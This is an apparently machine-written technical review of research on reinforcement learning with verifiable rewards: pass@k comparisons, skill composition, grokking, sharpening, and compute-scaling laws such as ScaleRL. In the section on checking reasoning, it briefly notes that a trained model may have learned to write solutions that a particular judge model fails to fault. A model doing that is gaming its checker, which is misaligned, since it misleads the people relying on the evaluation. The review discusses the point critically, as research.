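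Across 36 combinations of pretraining and reinforcement learning, pretraining loss (the error in predicting moves in unseen human games) was a very good guide to pass@1 after reinforcement learning. The rank correlation between the two was −0.93 at the smallest amount of reinforcement learning compute and −0.99 at 10,000 times as much. Models that had seen more games also improved faster. The team combined both effects in one formula:

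$$\text{pass@1} \approx f(L) + g(N,T)\,\log_{10}\frac{C}{10^{20}}.$$

Here $L$ is the pretraining loss, $N$ the number of parameters, $T$ the number of pretraining tokens and $C$ the number of arithmetic operations spent on reinforcement learning. The function $f$ gives the score at $C = 10^{20}$, and $g$ gives the gain from each tenfold increase in $C$. The formula applies only before the gains level off.

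In the best runs of the 20-million-parameter model, reinforcement learning's share of compute rose from 5% at small budgets to 32% at large ones. With little pretraining, extra reinforcement learning didn't make up for the weak starting model. Once the model was good enough, extra practice on puzzles helped more than extra games.

These results are for a single attempt per puzzle. With 16 attempts (pass@16), the 20-million-parameter model still improved, but larger models' scores stayed nearly flat, and some fell slightly. Additional pretraining often raised pass@16 more than using the same compute for reinforcement learning.

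A chess position has a short list of legal moves, so Shen and colleagues could measure how training changed the probability of each one. If reinforcement learning sharpened the move probabilities equally in every position, the new probabilities would be proportional to the old ones raised to some fixed power above 1. The fitted power increased during training, but the fit was only moderate and the power varied widely between positions.

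On easy puzzles, training mostly reinforced correct moves that were already among the model's top three. On hard puzzles, it more often raised a correct move from below 5% probability into the top three, but it also more often reinforced a wrong move the model already favoured while the correct move stayed outside the top three. The team attributes the flat pass@16 to this mix of effects.

The 5% threshold is generous, since a move with a 3% chance appears in 39% of sets of 16 samples. The starting model could therefore easily produce many of the surfaced moves. But a puzzle can require several in a row, and the model would produce three moves at 3% each only about once in 37,000 attempts.

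To check the pattern on text, the team pretrained a 1-billion-parameter language model on up to 200 billion tokens, mostly mathematics, and applied reinforcement learning to checkpoints saved during pretraining. Lower pretraining loss again predicted higher pass@1, and checkpoints with more pretraining again improved faster. The experiment used one model size and measured only pass@1, so it supports the scaling relationship but not the findings about rare moves.

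### Problems slightly too hard for the starting model

*On the Interplay of Pre-Training, Mid-Training, and RL on Reasoning Language Models* (Zhang, Neubig and Yue, 2025) found that RL produced clear gains when models had many attempts at each problem, but only on some problems. The researchers pretrained 100-million-parameter models on 10 billion tokens of machine-generated word problems, each with 2 to 10 arithmetic operations. They counted a solution as correct only if every intermediate step was right, so lucky guesses did not count.

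On problems in the pretraining range, GRPO raised pass@1 but never pass@128. On longer problems, it raised pass@128 by up to 42 points when the training problems had 11 to 14 operations, which the starting model occasionally solved. The improvement extended to problems with 15 to 20 operations, which were longer than any the model had been trained on. Training on problems that were far too hard for the model did not produce a similar gain.

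Another experiment varied how much of the pretraining data came from a particular story setting. Pretraining covered problems of up to 20 operations in one setting, such as animals in a zoo, but only two-operation problems in another. Reinforcement learning then used both settings equally. When the second setting made up 0.1% of the pretraining data or less, the model failed to transfer its skills to that setting. At 1%, it succeeded, even on problems with 20 operations.

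Zhang and colleagues also tested *mid-training*, an extra stage of ordinary next-token prediction on a narrower set of data. At equal compute, mid-training followed by reinforcement learning beat reinforcement learning alone by 10.8 points on the hardest problems. Light reinforcement learning gave the best pass@1 on problems with 11 to 14 operations, but longer problems benefited from more of it.

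### Combining skills the model already has

Yuan, Chen and colleagues (2025), in *From f(x) and g(x) to f(g(x))*, tested whether a model that can perform two operations separately can learn from outcome rewards to chain them. They wrote 25 functions that transform strings, for example by removing vowels, and gave them meaningless names such as func_16. They first taught Llama-3.1-8B-Instruct each function separately through *rejection fine-tuning*, in which a model answers many questions and is then trained only on its correct answers. They included the functions' definitions in the prompts when generating the answers but left them out of the training data, so the model had to memorise what each function does.

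The team then trained copies of this model with a right-or-wrong reward and tested them on functions not used in this training. Training on single functions brought accuracy on single functions to about 90%, but accuracy stayed below 25% on pairs and near zero on chains of three or more. Training on pairs raised accuracy on chains of three from 5% to about 30%, and on chains of four from 1% to 15%. Rejection fine-tuning on the same pairs reached only 15% on pairs and never more than 2.6% on chains of three.

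On chains of five functions, the lead of a model trained on both single functions and pairs grew from 4 points with one attempt to about 25 with 1,024. If training had only sharpened the model, the lead would have shrunk with more attempts, as it did on single functions and pairs.

The skill also carried over to Countdown, a puzzle solved by writing an arithmetic expression with a given value. String training raised accuracy on three-number puzzles from 17% to 35% in a model that had already learned the basics of Countdown, but a model without those basics failed completely.

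Whether chaining was new to Llama is less clear. Its pretraining text very likely contained nested function calls, and before reinforcement learning, most of its failures on chains of three came from ignoring the nesting. Fine-tuning on about 116,000 single-function examples may have encouraged this error, in which case reinforcement learning partly reversed an effect of fine-tuning.

Two more papers support the need for composed problems in training. *OMEGA* (2025) trained models on separate mathematical skills. The models often scored over 69% on each skill but usually failed when a problem required two together. Yuan and colleagues suggest that they failed because the training didn't reward combining skills. *Compositional Reasoning in Language Models under Reinforcement Learning Post-Training* (2026) similarly reports that practice on separate skills may not be enough for composed tasks,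 although practice on composed tasks also improves the separate skills.

In *Select and Improve*, Krishnamurthy, Huang and Rajaraman (2026) found a stricter limit. They taught Qwen2.5-1.5B-Instruct to do arithmetic on 11 relabelled numbers. In some problems, the model had to apply a list of operations to a starting number and find the result. In others, it had to find the starting number from the operations and the result. They trained one group of models only on solutions that work forward through the operations, another only on solutions that work backward, and a third on a random mix of both. They then trained all the models with GRPO on longer problems.

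| Solutions shown before GRPO | Find the result | Find the starting number | All problems |
|---|---|---|---|
| Forward only | 97.1% → 99.3% | 10.7% → 11.0% | 57.0% → 58.3% |
| Backward only | 11.9% → 11.6% | 38.9% → 96.0% | 24.5% → 50.8% |
| Both | 64.3% → 97.1% | 27.1% → 94.1% | 47.0% → 95.7% |

The figures are pass@1 on problems with six to nine operations, before and after GRPO. The models learned to use the strategy that suits each type of problem, and became much better at carrying out the backward strategy. But no model that knew only one strategy discovered the other.

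In a separate test, the team used GRPO on chains of three to five linked problems. This greatly improved models that had already seen worked solutions to chains of two, but didn't help models that had seen only single problems. Krishnamurthy and colleagues note that this seems to conflict with the string experiment. The size of the jump may explain the difference, since the string models practised on chains of two before facing longer ones. The arithmetic runs were also short, at 500 to 1,000 updates with eight rollouts per problem.

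Jump size may not explain everything. In *Irreducible Supervision Enables Compositional Generalization in Post-Training*, Ma and Anand (2026) tested models of up to 32 billion parameters on program-writing tasks. They found that a handful of fine-tuning examples that no shortcut could solve was enough to teach composition. Reinforcement learning preserved this ability but did not extend it to deeper combinations.

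How well a model combines skills depends on the shape of the combination as well as its length. *How Does RL Post-training Induce Skill Composition?* (Park, Kaur and Arora, 2025) breaks Countdown solutions into trees of sub-calculations. Models trained only with reinforcement learning generalised to problems with more numbers and to unfamiliar tree shapes. They mastered shallow, balanced trees before deep, lopsided ones, and remained unreliable on trees with most of their depth on the right.

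### Shortcuts that pretraining never showed

In the string and arithmetic experiments, the starting model's pretraining data were unknown. In *How New Reasoning Strategies Emerge in RL Post-Training*, Abdulsalam, Patel and Saxe (2026) avoided this problem by pretraining a small transformer from scratch on a rewriting game. Each of 20 letters expands into one or more longer strings, and each string contracts back to exactly one letter. The pretraining data consisted of random chains of single expansions and contractions.

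In reinforcement learning, the model had to contract a long word to one target letter within 256 tokens. The reward depended only on the format and the final letter. On harder problems, the full series of single steps doesn't fit within the limit, so the model needs shortcuts. If *ae* contracts to *c* and *bc* contracts to *a*, for example, it can validly rewrite *bae* as *a* in one step.

The starting model solved none of the 32 problems in the two hardest groups with 1,024 attempts at each, so its average success rate on them was below about one in 10,000. After GRPO, the model could solve such problems within 16 attempts, although it had trained only on the three easier groups. Shortcuts began to spread after about 5,000 updates and outnumbered single contractions after about 12,500.

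Rejection fine-tuning improved faster at first and then stalled. It trains the model to reproduce every step in a successful rollout, including invalid steps that happened to do no harm, whereas GRPO also makes steps less likely if they are more common in failures than in successes.

Since pretraining contained only single steps, the model must have learned the shortcuts during GRPO. But the problems were hard because of the token limit, and with a higher limit the starting model might have solved some of them one step at a time. The experiment therefore shows the model learning a new method for a familiar kind of task.

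The pretraining data also mattered, because shortcuts emerged reliably only if contractions had often followed one another in it. Far fewer shortcuts appeared when the contractions were scattered, even though their overall number was about the same.

### Sudden success after long stagnation

Sun, Cao and colleagues (2025), in *RL Grokking Recipe*, started from problems that a public model couldn't solve. They turned Manufactoria, a 2010 browser game about sorting robots by the coloured tape they carry, into their own programming language and wrote new puzzles for it. On one family of puzzles, Qwen3-4B-Instruct failed all 128 attempts at every test problem.

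GRPO with a pass-or-fail reward did not improve the model, because no rollout succeeded. The team then rewarded each program for the share of test cases it passed, which is still one number per rollout but gives credit for partial progress. The reward levelled off after about 100 updates, with fewer than 1% of programs passing every test.

From there, the team went back to the pass-or-fail reward. The success rate stayed below 1% for about 450 more updates and then jumped to nearly 100%. Researchers call such a delayed jump *grokking*. The model could still have been learning while the curve looked flat. Each update used 768 rollouts, so even at a success rate of 0.1%, about half the updates would include at least one success.

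Practice on related puzzles could replace the partial-credit stage, but only if those puzzles required similar skills. Puzzles about matching colour patterns prepared the model for the target family, which asks whether a tape contains a given sequence, but puzzles of similar difficulty about comparing binary numbers didn't. On a harder family, the model never wrote a fully correct program, even with partial credit.

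Sun and colleagues also trained the model to write simulations of bouncing balls. After practice on separate features such as gravity and moving walls, it solved 60–70% of the problems in several unseen combinations of those features, up from almost none. It still solved almost none of the problems that needed a different approach, such as finding paths that repeat perfectly.

### From toy tasks to large models

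Together, these experiments show that outcome rewards can produce solutions that the starting model almost never finds, as long as the model has the component skills and some rollouts earn a reward. They don't show how often large models meet those conditions.

A few results extend to larger models. Abdulsalam and colleagues taught Qwen3-4B single steps for simplifying logic circuits, then repeated their test on it. In four groups of 40 circuits that were too long to solve step by step, the model trained with GRPO solved 27, 20, 6 and 4 within 16 attempts, while the starting model rarely succeeded in 1,024 attempts. The trained model also used a shortcut that training had never required, and applied it correctly in seven of nine circuits.

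*Composition-RL* (2026) joined ordinary training problems into pairs, so that the answer to one became an input to the other. Training on pairs instead of the original problems raised accuracy on chains of three problems from 40% to 69% in a 4-billion-parameter model and from 58% to 78% in a 30-billion-parameter one. These models could already solve many such chains, so the result is evidence that practice on compositions helps at scale, but not that it taught the models a new skill.

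There are good reasons to expect language models to behave differently. Shen and colleagues point out that their chess models use a vocabulary of 81 tokens, need no knowledge of the world, and are given puzzles with one accepted answer that a program can check exactly. In a toy experiment, the model also trains only on one family of problems. A model trained on a large mixed dataset returns to any one hard problem much less often, as Sun and colleagues observe, so a jump in performance that took hundreds of updates in isolation might never happen.

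The error could also be in the opposite direction. Large models know many related skills, so they have more partial successes to build on than a 100-million-parameter model trained on word problems does. *Atomic Skills are the Prerequisite* (2025) found that after a model had learned two component skills, as few as 50 combined examples noticeably improved its ability to use them together. If a large model already has most of the components, it may have less left to learn from outcome rewards, but it may need few examples to learn it.

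## Sampling tests: do trained models solve problems the starting model cannot?

To test whether ordinary training runs add reasoning ability, researchers sample hundreds of attempts per problem from a public model and its RLVR-trained version, then compare pass@k. If training only made the model more likely to produce solutions it could already find, the starting model should catch up as $k$ grows.

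### Starting models overtake trained ones

Yue, Chen and colleagues (2025) started the debate with the comparison in *Does Reinforcement Learning Really Incentivize Reasoning Capacity in LLMs*. They tested Qwen2.5 models with 7, 14 and 32 billion parameters and Llama-3.1-8B on six mathematics benchmarks. They tested other models on programming and on mathematics with images. Most of the trained versions came from public projects that had used GRPO. The largest $k$ they used was usually 128, 256 or 1,024, depending on the benchmark.

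The trained models did better with one attempt per problem, but the starting models caught up within tens or hundreds of attempts and then overtook them. On Minerva, a benchmark with many physics problems, the 32-billion-parameter starting model led by about 9 points at 128 attempts. On AIME 2024, the 7-billion-parameter starting model solved 23 of the 30 problems at least once. Its trained version solved 19, all of which the starting model also solved.

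The team also trained Qwen2.5-7B themselves on Omni-MATH, a set of olympiad-level problems, and measured how coverage changed during a GRPO run.

| Updates | Pass@1, training problems | Pass@256, training problems | Pass@1, test problems | Pass@256, test problems |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| 0 | 9.9% | 67.2% | 10.2% | 69.1% |
| 150 | 26.1% | 66.3% | 25.1% | 68.3% |
| 300 | 33.6% | 65.3% | 27.1% | 66.6% |
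| 450 | 42.5% | 64.3% | 28.3% | 63.9% |

In the first 150 updates, pass@1 on the test problems rose by 15 points and pass@256 fell by less than 1. In the next 300, pass@1 rose by 16 points on the training problems but by only 3 on the test problems, and test pass@256 fell by more than 4. So most of the drop in test pass@256 came after the first 150 updates, when the model was improving mainly on the training problems.

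Six algorithms, including PPO and GRPO, gave similar results. Three of the six matched or slightly beat the starting model's pass@256 on the Omni-MATH test problems, so the starting model did not always overtake the trained models, even in this study.

Yue and colleagues concluded that the trained models' reasoning was already present in the starting models. Part of their evidence was perplexity, a measure of how unlikely a text is under a model, averaged over its tokens. On two AIME problems, the trained model's responses had about the same perplexity under the starting model as the more typical of the starting model's own responses. This evidence is weaker than it seems, because averaging can hide a few very unlikely tokens. Suppose a 1,000-token solution depends on three tokens to which the starting model gives a 1% chance each. Compared with three tokens given a 100% chance, they raise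 the perplexity by only 1.4% but make the solution a million times less likely.

Coverage did widen when a stronger teacher supplied the reasoning. DeepSeek fine-tuned Qwen2.5-Math-7B on solutions written by DeepSeek-R1, and the resulting model had a much higher pass@k than the starting model at every k tested. Yue and colleagues took this to mean that distillation, unlike RLVR, can introduce new reasoning patterns. However, DeepSeek-R1 had itself learned to reason largely through RLVR, on a far larger model. The comparison shows that a small model can learn more from a strong teacher than from its own attempts, but it doesn't show that outcome rewards can't produce the teacher's reasoning.

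### How a crossover arises

A test with two problems is enough to produce the pattern. Suppose the starting model solves each problem in 10% of its attempts. After training, it solves one in 90% of its attempts and never solves the other.

| Attempts per problem | Pass@k before training | Pass@k after training |
|---|---|---|
| 1 | 10% | 45% |
| 4 | 34% | 50% |
| 8 | 57% | 50% |
| 16 | 81% | 50% |
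| 64 | 99.9% | 50% |

The starting model overtakes the trained model at seven attempts. Pass@1 averages success rates across problems, so a large gain on one problem can hide a drop to zero on another. At large $k$, pass@k mostly counts the problems with a success rate well above $1/k$, so it makes little difference whether a model solves a problem in 10% or 90% of attempts. Researchers call higher pass@1 with lower pass@k at large $k$ *pass@k inversion*. Liu's theorem gives conditions that guarantee it.

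### Sharpening without training

If RLVR only sharpens a model, a better way of sampling from the starting model should achieve the same result with no training at all. Karan and Du (2025) tested this in *Reasoning with Sampling*. Their method draws complete rollouts from the distribution

$$p_\alpha(y) \propto p(y)^\alpha,$$

where $p(y)$ is the starting model's probability of rollout $y$ and $\alpha$ is greater than 1. This makes likely rollouts more likely and unlikely ones rarer.

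Lowering the sampling temperature has a different effect, because it sharpens each token's distribution separately. Suppose a solution can begin with step A (60%) or step B (40%). After A, the model has three equally likely continuations, so each complete rollout has a probability of 20%. After B, it has only one, so that rollout has a probability of 40%. With $\alpha = 4$, sharpening the first step alone, as a lower temperature does, raises A's share to 84%. Sharpening complete rollouts instead raises B's share to 84%, because $0.4^4$ is much larger than $3 \times 0.2^4$. Sharpening complete rollouts therefore favours steps after which the probability is concentrated on few continuations.

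There are too many possible rollouts to add up all their probabilities, so the algorithm starts from an ordinary rollout, repeatedly rewrites part of it, and keeps or rejects each change according to the model's own probabilities. It needs no verifier, but uses much more computation for each answer. Karan and Du found that the algorithm could match the single-attempt accuracy of models trained with reinforcement learning.

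Their result suggests that a large part of the usual gain in pass@1 requires no new knowledge. Raising the probabilities to a power doesn't account for the whole gain, as the inconsistent AIME results in *What RL Brings to Reasoning* showed. It also can't explain success on problems where every correct rollout is much less likely than the wrong ones, because it makes those correct rollouts even rarer.

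### Right answers from faulty reasoning

Most pass@k tests in mathematics check only the final answer, so guessing can raise a model's score. A program that picked AIME answers at random would get about 64% of the problems right if it had 1,024 attempts at each.

*Reinforcement Learning with Verifiable Rewards Implicitly Incentivizes Correct Reasoning in Base LLMs* (Wen, Liu and colleagues, 2026) therefore counted an attempt as a success only if both its final answer and its reasoning were correct. The team compared Qwen2.5-32B with DAPO-Qwen-32B, a version trained on 17,000 mathematics problems. An 8-billion-parameter reasoning model checked each solution several times, and the team inspected doubtful cases by hand.

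When answers alone were counted, the starting model overtook the trained one, as Yue and colleagues had found. With the stricter count, the trained model stayed clearly ahead on AIME 2024 and 2025 at every $k$ up to 1,024. The difference was small on two easier benchmarks, where the starting model could already find sound solutions, and training did not improve results on Minerva.

A reward based only on the final answer can favour sound reasoning, because sound reasoning reaches the right answer more often. Suppose a fifth of a model's rollouts are sound, and that sound rollouts reach the right answer 90% of the time and flawed ones 10%. In a large GRPO group, the average advantage is then about +1.46 for sound rollouts and −0.36 for flawed ones. Wen and colleagues prove a general version of this result. It explains why sound reasoning becomes more frequent, but not why a model would start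 solving new problems.

The result depends on the judge, and the team acknowledges that the trained model may partly have learned to write solutions in which this particular judge finds no error. Yue and colleagues had also checked reasoning by hand and found little sign that the starting model relied more on luck. Among problems from GSM8K, a set of school mathematics questions, that each model solved in under 5% of attempts, the starting model had at least one sound solution for 24 of 25 and the trained model for 23 of 25. On the hardest AIME problems, the starting model had one for five of six and the trained model for four of six. These checks cover few problems, and the AIME check used 7-billion-parameter models, so they don't refute the result for the larger model.

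Programming offers a cleaner test, because a program is unlikely to pass a full set of tests by luck. Here too the findings differ, and the training recipe evidently matters. Yue and colleagues saw starting models overtake trained ones on LiveCodeBench, a collection of competition problems. Wen and colleagues compared a different pair, DeepSeek-R1-Distill-Qwen-7B and a version that Nvidia trained further with RLVR. The trained model kept its lead at large $k$ on most releases of LiveCodeBench. Another trained version of the same starting model also stayed ahead, and its advantage came from medium and hard problems.

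### Tasks on which coverage widens

The length and breadth of training may also matter. In *ProRL* (2025), Mingjie Liu and colleagues trained a model for much longer than usual and reported wider coverage, especially on tasks where the starting model was weak. According to Wen and colleagues, the *ProRL* team suspected that earlier runs were limited to one domain and ended before real exploration could begin, but also acknowledged some loss of pass@k.

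Cheng, Huang and colleagues at the University of California, Berkeley, found in *How RL Reshapes LLM Reasoning* (October 2026) that coverage can widen even in a short run. They trained Qwen3-14B-Base and Gemma-3-12B-IT on 48,000 mathematics problems, using 200 GRPO updates with 16 rollouts on each of 512 problems. They then drew 1,024 samples per problem on tests that included BoxNet, a set of 100 planning puzzles about moving coloured boxes to their targets.

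| Model and test | Pass@1, before → after | Pass@1024, before → after |
|---|---|---|
| Qwen, MATH500 | 73.0% → 87.1% | 97.8% → 96.6% |
| Qwen, AIME 2024 | 15.7% → 33.5% | 90.0% → 83.3% |
| Qwen, AIME 2025 | 12.0% → 24.0% | 76.7% → 83.3% |
| Qwen, BoxNet | 3.8% → 9.9% | 34% → 51% |
| Gemma, MATH500 | 81.3% → 82.7% | 94.8% → 94.4% |
| Gemma, AIME 2024 | 24.4% → 27.8% | 80.0% → 76.7% |
| Gemma, AIME 2025 | 18.1% → 20.5% | 66.7% → 60.0% |
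| Gemma, BoxNet | 9.1% → 7.3% | 16% → 30% |

Coverage fell on five of the six mathematics tests and rose on BoxNet for both models, although neither had trained on planning puzzles. On BoxNet, the trained Qwen's lead over its starting model grew from 6 points with one attempt to 17 with 1,024, whereas sharpening would make the lead shrink. The trained Gemma solved 14 additional puzzles but became so much less reliable on the 16 it could already solve that its pass@1 fell, which is the reverse of the usual tradeoff.

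One puzzle requires the model to move a blue box to an adjacent square before delivering three boxes. Gemma failed all 1,024 attempts before training and succeeded in 749 afterwards.

The AIME shifts are much weaker evidence, because each benchmark has only 30 problems. Two problems account for all of Qwen's loss on AIME 2024, and the starting model had solved one of them in only three of its 1,024 attempts and the other in only one. Two other problems account for the gain on AIME 2025, and the trained model solved one of them only once. Cheng and colleagues calculate that chance alone would produce a shift at least this lopsided half the time.

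Adding 5,000 programming problems to the training data raised Qwen's BoxNet coverage further, to 67%. But on CodeContests, a set of competitive programming problems, coverage fell from 63.1% to 60.5%, whereas training on mathematics alone had raised it slightly. So the effect of training on coverage depends on the starting model, the training data and the test.

### Fewer strategies per question

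To see how the mathematics training changed Qwen's solutions, Cheng and colleagues collected 16 responses to each of 240 mathematics, science and programming questions from Qwen before and after the training. GPT-5.6-Luna, an OpenAI model, described the strategy in each response and grouped responses that used the same strategy, without seeing which model had written them. A second OpenAI model checked the results.

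The average number of distinct strategies per question fell from 3.24 to 2.66. In one programming question, the task is to find the smallest difference between two numbers that are at least a given distance apart in a list. The starting model used three strategies, including a binary search in half of its responses. After training, all 16 responses used the binary search.

However, 12.7% of the trained model's responses used a strategy that appeared in none of the starting model's 16 responses to the same question. On another programming question, the starting model always compared pairs of positions directly, while the trained model used a binary search in 11 of its 16 responses. The starting model may still use such strategies occasionally. If it uses a strategy in 5% of its attempts, 16 samples miss it 44% of the time. A second batch from the starting model would therefore also contain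 strategies that the first lacked, and only the trained model's excess over that baseline would count as a change due to training.

Cheng and colleagues explain both the gains and the losses with a model that, like Liu's, picks a strategy from a fixed list and then carries it out. Unlike in Liu's model, the preferred strategies can differ from problem to problem. Training on one problem raises the probability of the strategies that work there, and this change carries over to other problems in proportion to how similar their internal features are in the network. In the idealised limit, the trained model keeps only the strategies with the most support from related training problems, and their relative frequencies stay the same.

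Suppose the starting model compares all pairs in 90% of its attempts, sorts the list first in 8%, and uses a binary search in 2%. Suppose also that training on problems that favour sorting and binary search changes these shares to 0%, 80% and 20%. If the model carries out every strategy correctly, pass@16 rises from 28% to 97% on a problem that only a binary search solves, and falls from almost 100% to zero on a problem that requires comparing all pairs. Training can therefore raise or lower pass@16 without teaching the model a new strategy.

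This account explains why the same training can help on one test and hurt on another, and why Qwen and Gemma can respond differently to the same data. But like Liu's theorem, it can't show whether training creates strategies. It is also hard to use for prediction, because nobody can list a real model's strategies or measure their support in advance.

### Which problems drop out

Zhou (2026), in *When RLVR Shrinks the Reasoning Boundary*, argues that the losses fall mainly on problems that the starting model rarely solves but can still solve with repeated sampling. Zhou defines these as problems with a success rate below 10% but a better than 40% chance of at least one success in 256 attempts, which requires a success rate of at least about 0.2%.

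Near the bottom of that range, all eight rollouts fail in almost every group, so the group provides no training signal. Updates from other problems keep changing the shared parameters, which can make the rare correct approach even rarer before training samples and reinforces it.

The mechanism is plausible, but the measurements behind it are unreliable. Zhou reports that GRPO lost an average of 654 of these borderline problems in a diagnostic set of 3,000, but only 201 problems of all types in the same set. Zhou's paper also presents the pass@1 and pass@256 scores of its first GRPO run as new measurements, but they match scores that Yue and colleagues had already published, to the decimal on two benchmarks. Zhou's run lasted 1,000 updates, while Yue and colleagues' scores came after 150.

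The question-level records from Cheng and colleagues only partly support the idea. The two AIME 2024 problems that Qwen no longer solved after training fit it well. But Qwen had also solved one CodeContests problem in 375 of 1,024 attempts, at least once by sorting the numbers first. After training on mathematics and programming, it failed every time because all its programs were too slow. Training can therefore also make a model fail at a problem that it previously solved in more than a third of its attempts.

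### A lasting gap on formal specifications

The clearest counterexample to the sharpening account is *AuxSpec* (Wang, Yuan and colleagues, November 2026), which trained Qwen3.8-27B to turn programming problems written in English into formal specifications in Lean, a language for computer-checked mathematics and software. With up to 256 attempts per problem, the model solved 85.7% of 300 test problems before reinforcement learning and 96.3% after it. With eight attempts, the trained model already solved 88.2%, more than the starting model solved with 256. The trained model solved 33 problems that the starting model did not, and missed one that the starting model solved.

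The gap was still closing, from 13.0 points at 128 attempts to 10.6 at 256, partly because the trained model had only 11 problems left to solve. But the starting model was gaining less with each doubling of $k$, so it would probably need many times more attempts to catch up.

The training differed from standard RLVR in two ways that may have helped. The reward gave partial credit for passing some checks, such as compiling without errors, so most groups were still useful for training even when no rollout passed every check. Also, in 40% of each training batch, the model had to repair earlier failures, with compiler messages or a judge model's comments in the prompt.

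The starting model was also unusual because Wang and colleagues had already fine-tuned it on about 19,500 examples of the task and closely related ones. This fine-tuning cut its AIME 2025 score from 84% to 31%, and reinforcement learning brought the score back up to 69% without training on any AIME problems. Some of the gain on specifications may likewise have come from recovering general reasoning ability that the fine-tuning had suppressed.

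Judge models helped decide which specifications counted as correct in both training and the test. When experts reviewed 100 accepted outputs, they confirmed that 90 were correct. This 10% error rate matters more on hard problems, where one accepted attempt out of 256 counts as success.

### What a limited number of attempts cannot show

Sampling can't prove that a model is unable to solve a problem. At the 95% confidence level, the success rate could still be as high as 0.29% if 1,024 independent attempts all fail, or 1.2% if 256 do. The 33 specification problems that only the trained model solved may therefore include some that the starting model solves once in a few hundred attempts.

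For the same reason, ordinary sharpening can look like a new ability. If training raises the success rate on a problem from 0.01% to 1%, pass@256 rises from 2.5% to 92%. The starting model would need about 10,000 attempts on average to solve the problem once, and few researchers draw that many samples. Apparent losses are just as ambiguous, because when a problem drops out of a model's coverage, correct solutions to it may only have become rarer.

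Whether the starting model can solve a problem depends on how many attempts it gets, because no rollout has a probability of exactly zero. A solution that appears once in a million attempts will almost never appear for someone who can sample only a hundred.

Sampling temperature also affects the result. Yue and colleagues used a temperature of 0.6 for both models. Since training makes a model's outputs less varied, they also raised the trained model's temperature until its outputs were as varied as the starting model's. This slightly improved the trained model's pass@k, but it stayed below the starting model's, so lower variety explains only part of the loss. Test problems that appear in the pretraining data can also distort the comparison by helping the starting model recall an answer.

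Reporting the success rate on each problem, with a margin of error, is more informative than only counting the problems solved at least once. For the blue-box puzzle, Gemma's rate rose from at most 0.29% to 73%, an increase of at least 250-fold. That is too large to be a small change in how often the model finds an easy solution, but training could still have made a rare solution common. Sampling alone cannot distinguish a very rare strategy from an absent one. That requires either knowing what the pretraining data contained or calculating the probability that the starting model gives to the decisive steps.

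## Large training runs and reports on leading models

Many of the models in the sampling tests had trained for only a few hundred updates, so those tests offer little evidence about what happens when a developer uses far more compute to train with outcome rewards. Khatri, Madaan and colleagues (2025), in *The Art of Scaling Reinforcement Learning Compute for LLMs*, looked for a rule that predicts this. They used more than 400,000 GPU-hours (a GPU-hour is one graphics processor running for an hour), mostly to train an 8-billion-parameter model on mathematics problems. They measured pass@1 on 1,000 problems held out from the same collection, averaged over 16 rollouts per problem.

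### The sigmoid law

After a fast initial rise, the scores followed an S-shaped curve, or sigmoid:

$$R(C) = R_0 + \frac{A - R_0}{1 + (C_{\text{mid}}/C)^B}.$$

Here $R(C)$ is the score after compute $C$, and $R_0$ is the starting score. The ceiling $A$ is the score that the curve approaches but never reaches. The midpoint $C_{\text{mid}}$ is the compute at which the model has made half of its eventual gain, and $B$ sets how steep the curve is.

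| Compute, relative to the midpoint | Share of the total gain if $B = 1$ | Share of the total gain if $B = 2$ |
|---|---|---|
| One quarter | 20% | 6% |
| One half | 33% | 20% |
| Equal | 50% | 50% |
| 2 times | 67% | 80% |
| 4 times | 80% | 94% |
| 8 times | 89% | 98% |

Going from 20% to 80% of the gain takes 4 times as much compute when $B = 2$ and 16 times as much when $B = 1$.

### What moves the ceiling

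The law describes one model trained on one set of problems with one recipe. Khatri and colleagues fitted a new curve whenever they changed any of these. They combined the best choices into a recipe called ScaleRL and then varied it.

| ScaleRL run | Ceiling | Midpoint (GPU-hours) | $B$ |
|---|---|---|---|
| Standard (batch size 768) | 61.0% | 2,542 | 1.92 |
| Batch size 512 | 60.5% | 2,818 | 1.77 |
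| Batch size 2,048 | 64.5% | 10,909 | 1.70 |
| Longer rollouts | 64.5% | 11,272 | 1.89 |
| Larger model (Llama 4 Scout) | 71.0% | 4,242 | 1.65 |

Three repeats of the standard run suggested a margin of error of about 2 points on the ceiling. The 10-point gain from the larger model is therefore clear, while the 3.5-point gains from bigger batches and longer rollouts are less certain. The larger model surpassed the smaller one's performance using a sixth of the reinforcement learning compute.

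A training recipe with a higher performance ceiling can improve more slowly at first. According to the fitted curves, the standard run has made 79% of its eventual gain after 5,000 GPU-hours, while the run with longer rollouts has made only 18%. A team that compared the two at that point would probably pick the standard recipe, which has the lower ceiling.

Before settling on ScaleRL, Khatri and colleagues changed one element at a time in a weaker baseline similar to GRPO. The largest effect with published figures came from reducing rounding errors. Large training systems generate rollouts with one piece of software and compute updates with another, and the two give slightly different probabilities for the same token, which distorts the probability ratio in the policy-gradient formula. Using higher numerical precision in the network's last layer raised the fitted ceiling from 52% to 61%.

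The ceiling also depended on how training handled tokens whose probability had changed a lot. PPO-style clipping can remove such a token from the update. CISPO instead limits the token's weight but keeps it in the update, and it reached a much higher ceiling than the baseline's clipping.

Other choices mainly affected efficiency. These included how to normalise advantages, how to average over tokens and how to order problems. Sending updated parameters to the generating software while rollouts were in progress made training much faster. The paper is inconsistent about whether this also raised the performance ceiling.

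These results depend on the rest of the recipe. When the team removed one element at a time from ScaleRL and trained for 16,000 GPU-hours, every ceiling stayed within the margin of error. Even removing the precision fix made little difference in the 8-billion-parameter model. The earlier comparisons with the baseline are also less reliable because they began with runs of only about 4,000 GPU-hours, near the point where the baseline became unstable.

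A fitted ceiling is therefore not a general limit on outcome rewards. If a rounding problem can lower it by 9 points, a plateau in one run may reflect a fault the developers haven't found. *A Primer in Post-Training Reasoning Data* (2026) argues that training data and verifier quality can also move the ceiling.

### Predicting the 100,000 GPU-hour run

The longest run used a batch size of 2,048 and lasted 7,400 updates. The sigmoid fitted to the first 50,000 GPU-hours predicted a ceiling of 64.5%. A fit to the whole run gave 65.5%, so the forecast was within the margin of error.

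The estimated ceiling depended on the choice of curve. Khatri and colleagues fitted a power law, the usual form for pretraining, to the first half of the run and got a ceiling of 100%. Leaving out the first 5,000 GPU-hours lowered that estimate to 74%, while the sigmoid estimate stayed at 64.5%.

However, this was an easier test than the size of the run suggests. According to the fitted curve, the model had made 93% of its eventual gain by 50,000 GPU-hours and 98% by 100,000, so the second half of the run added at most about 3 points. The successful forecast shows that the curve can identify a plateau that has already begun, but not that it can predict one from the early gains.

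The plateau also applies only to pass@1. A pass@1 of 65% could correspond to a pass@16 of 65% or of almost 100%, depending on how the successes are spread across problems.

A smooth curve on held-out problems does not guarantee progress on other tasks. In runs with smaller batches, scores on other benchmarks stopped improving early, even though the held-out score continued to rise.

### Why a straight line cannot reveal a ceiling

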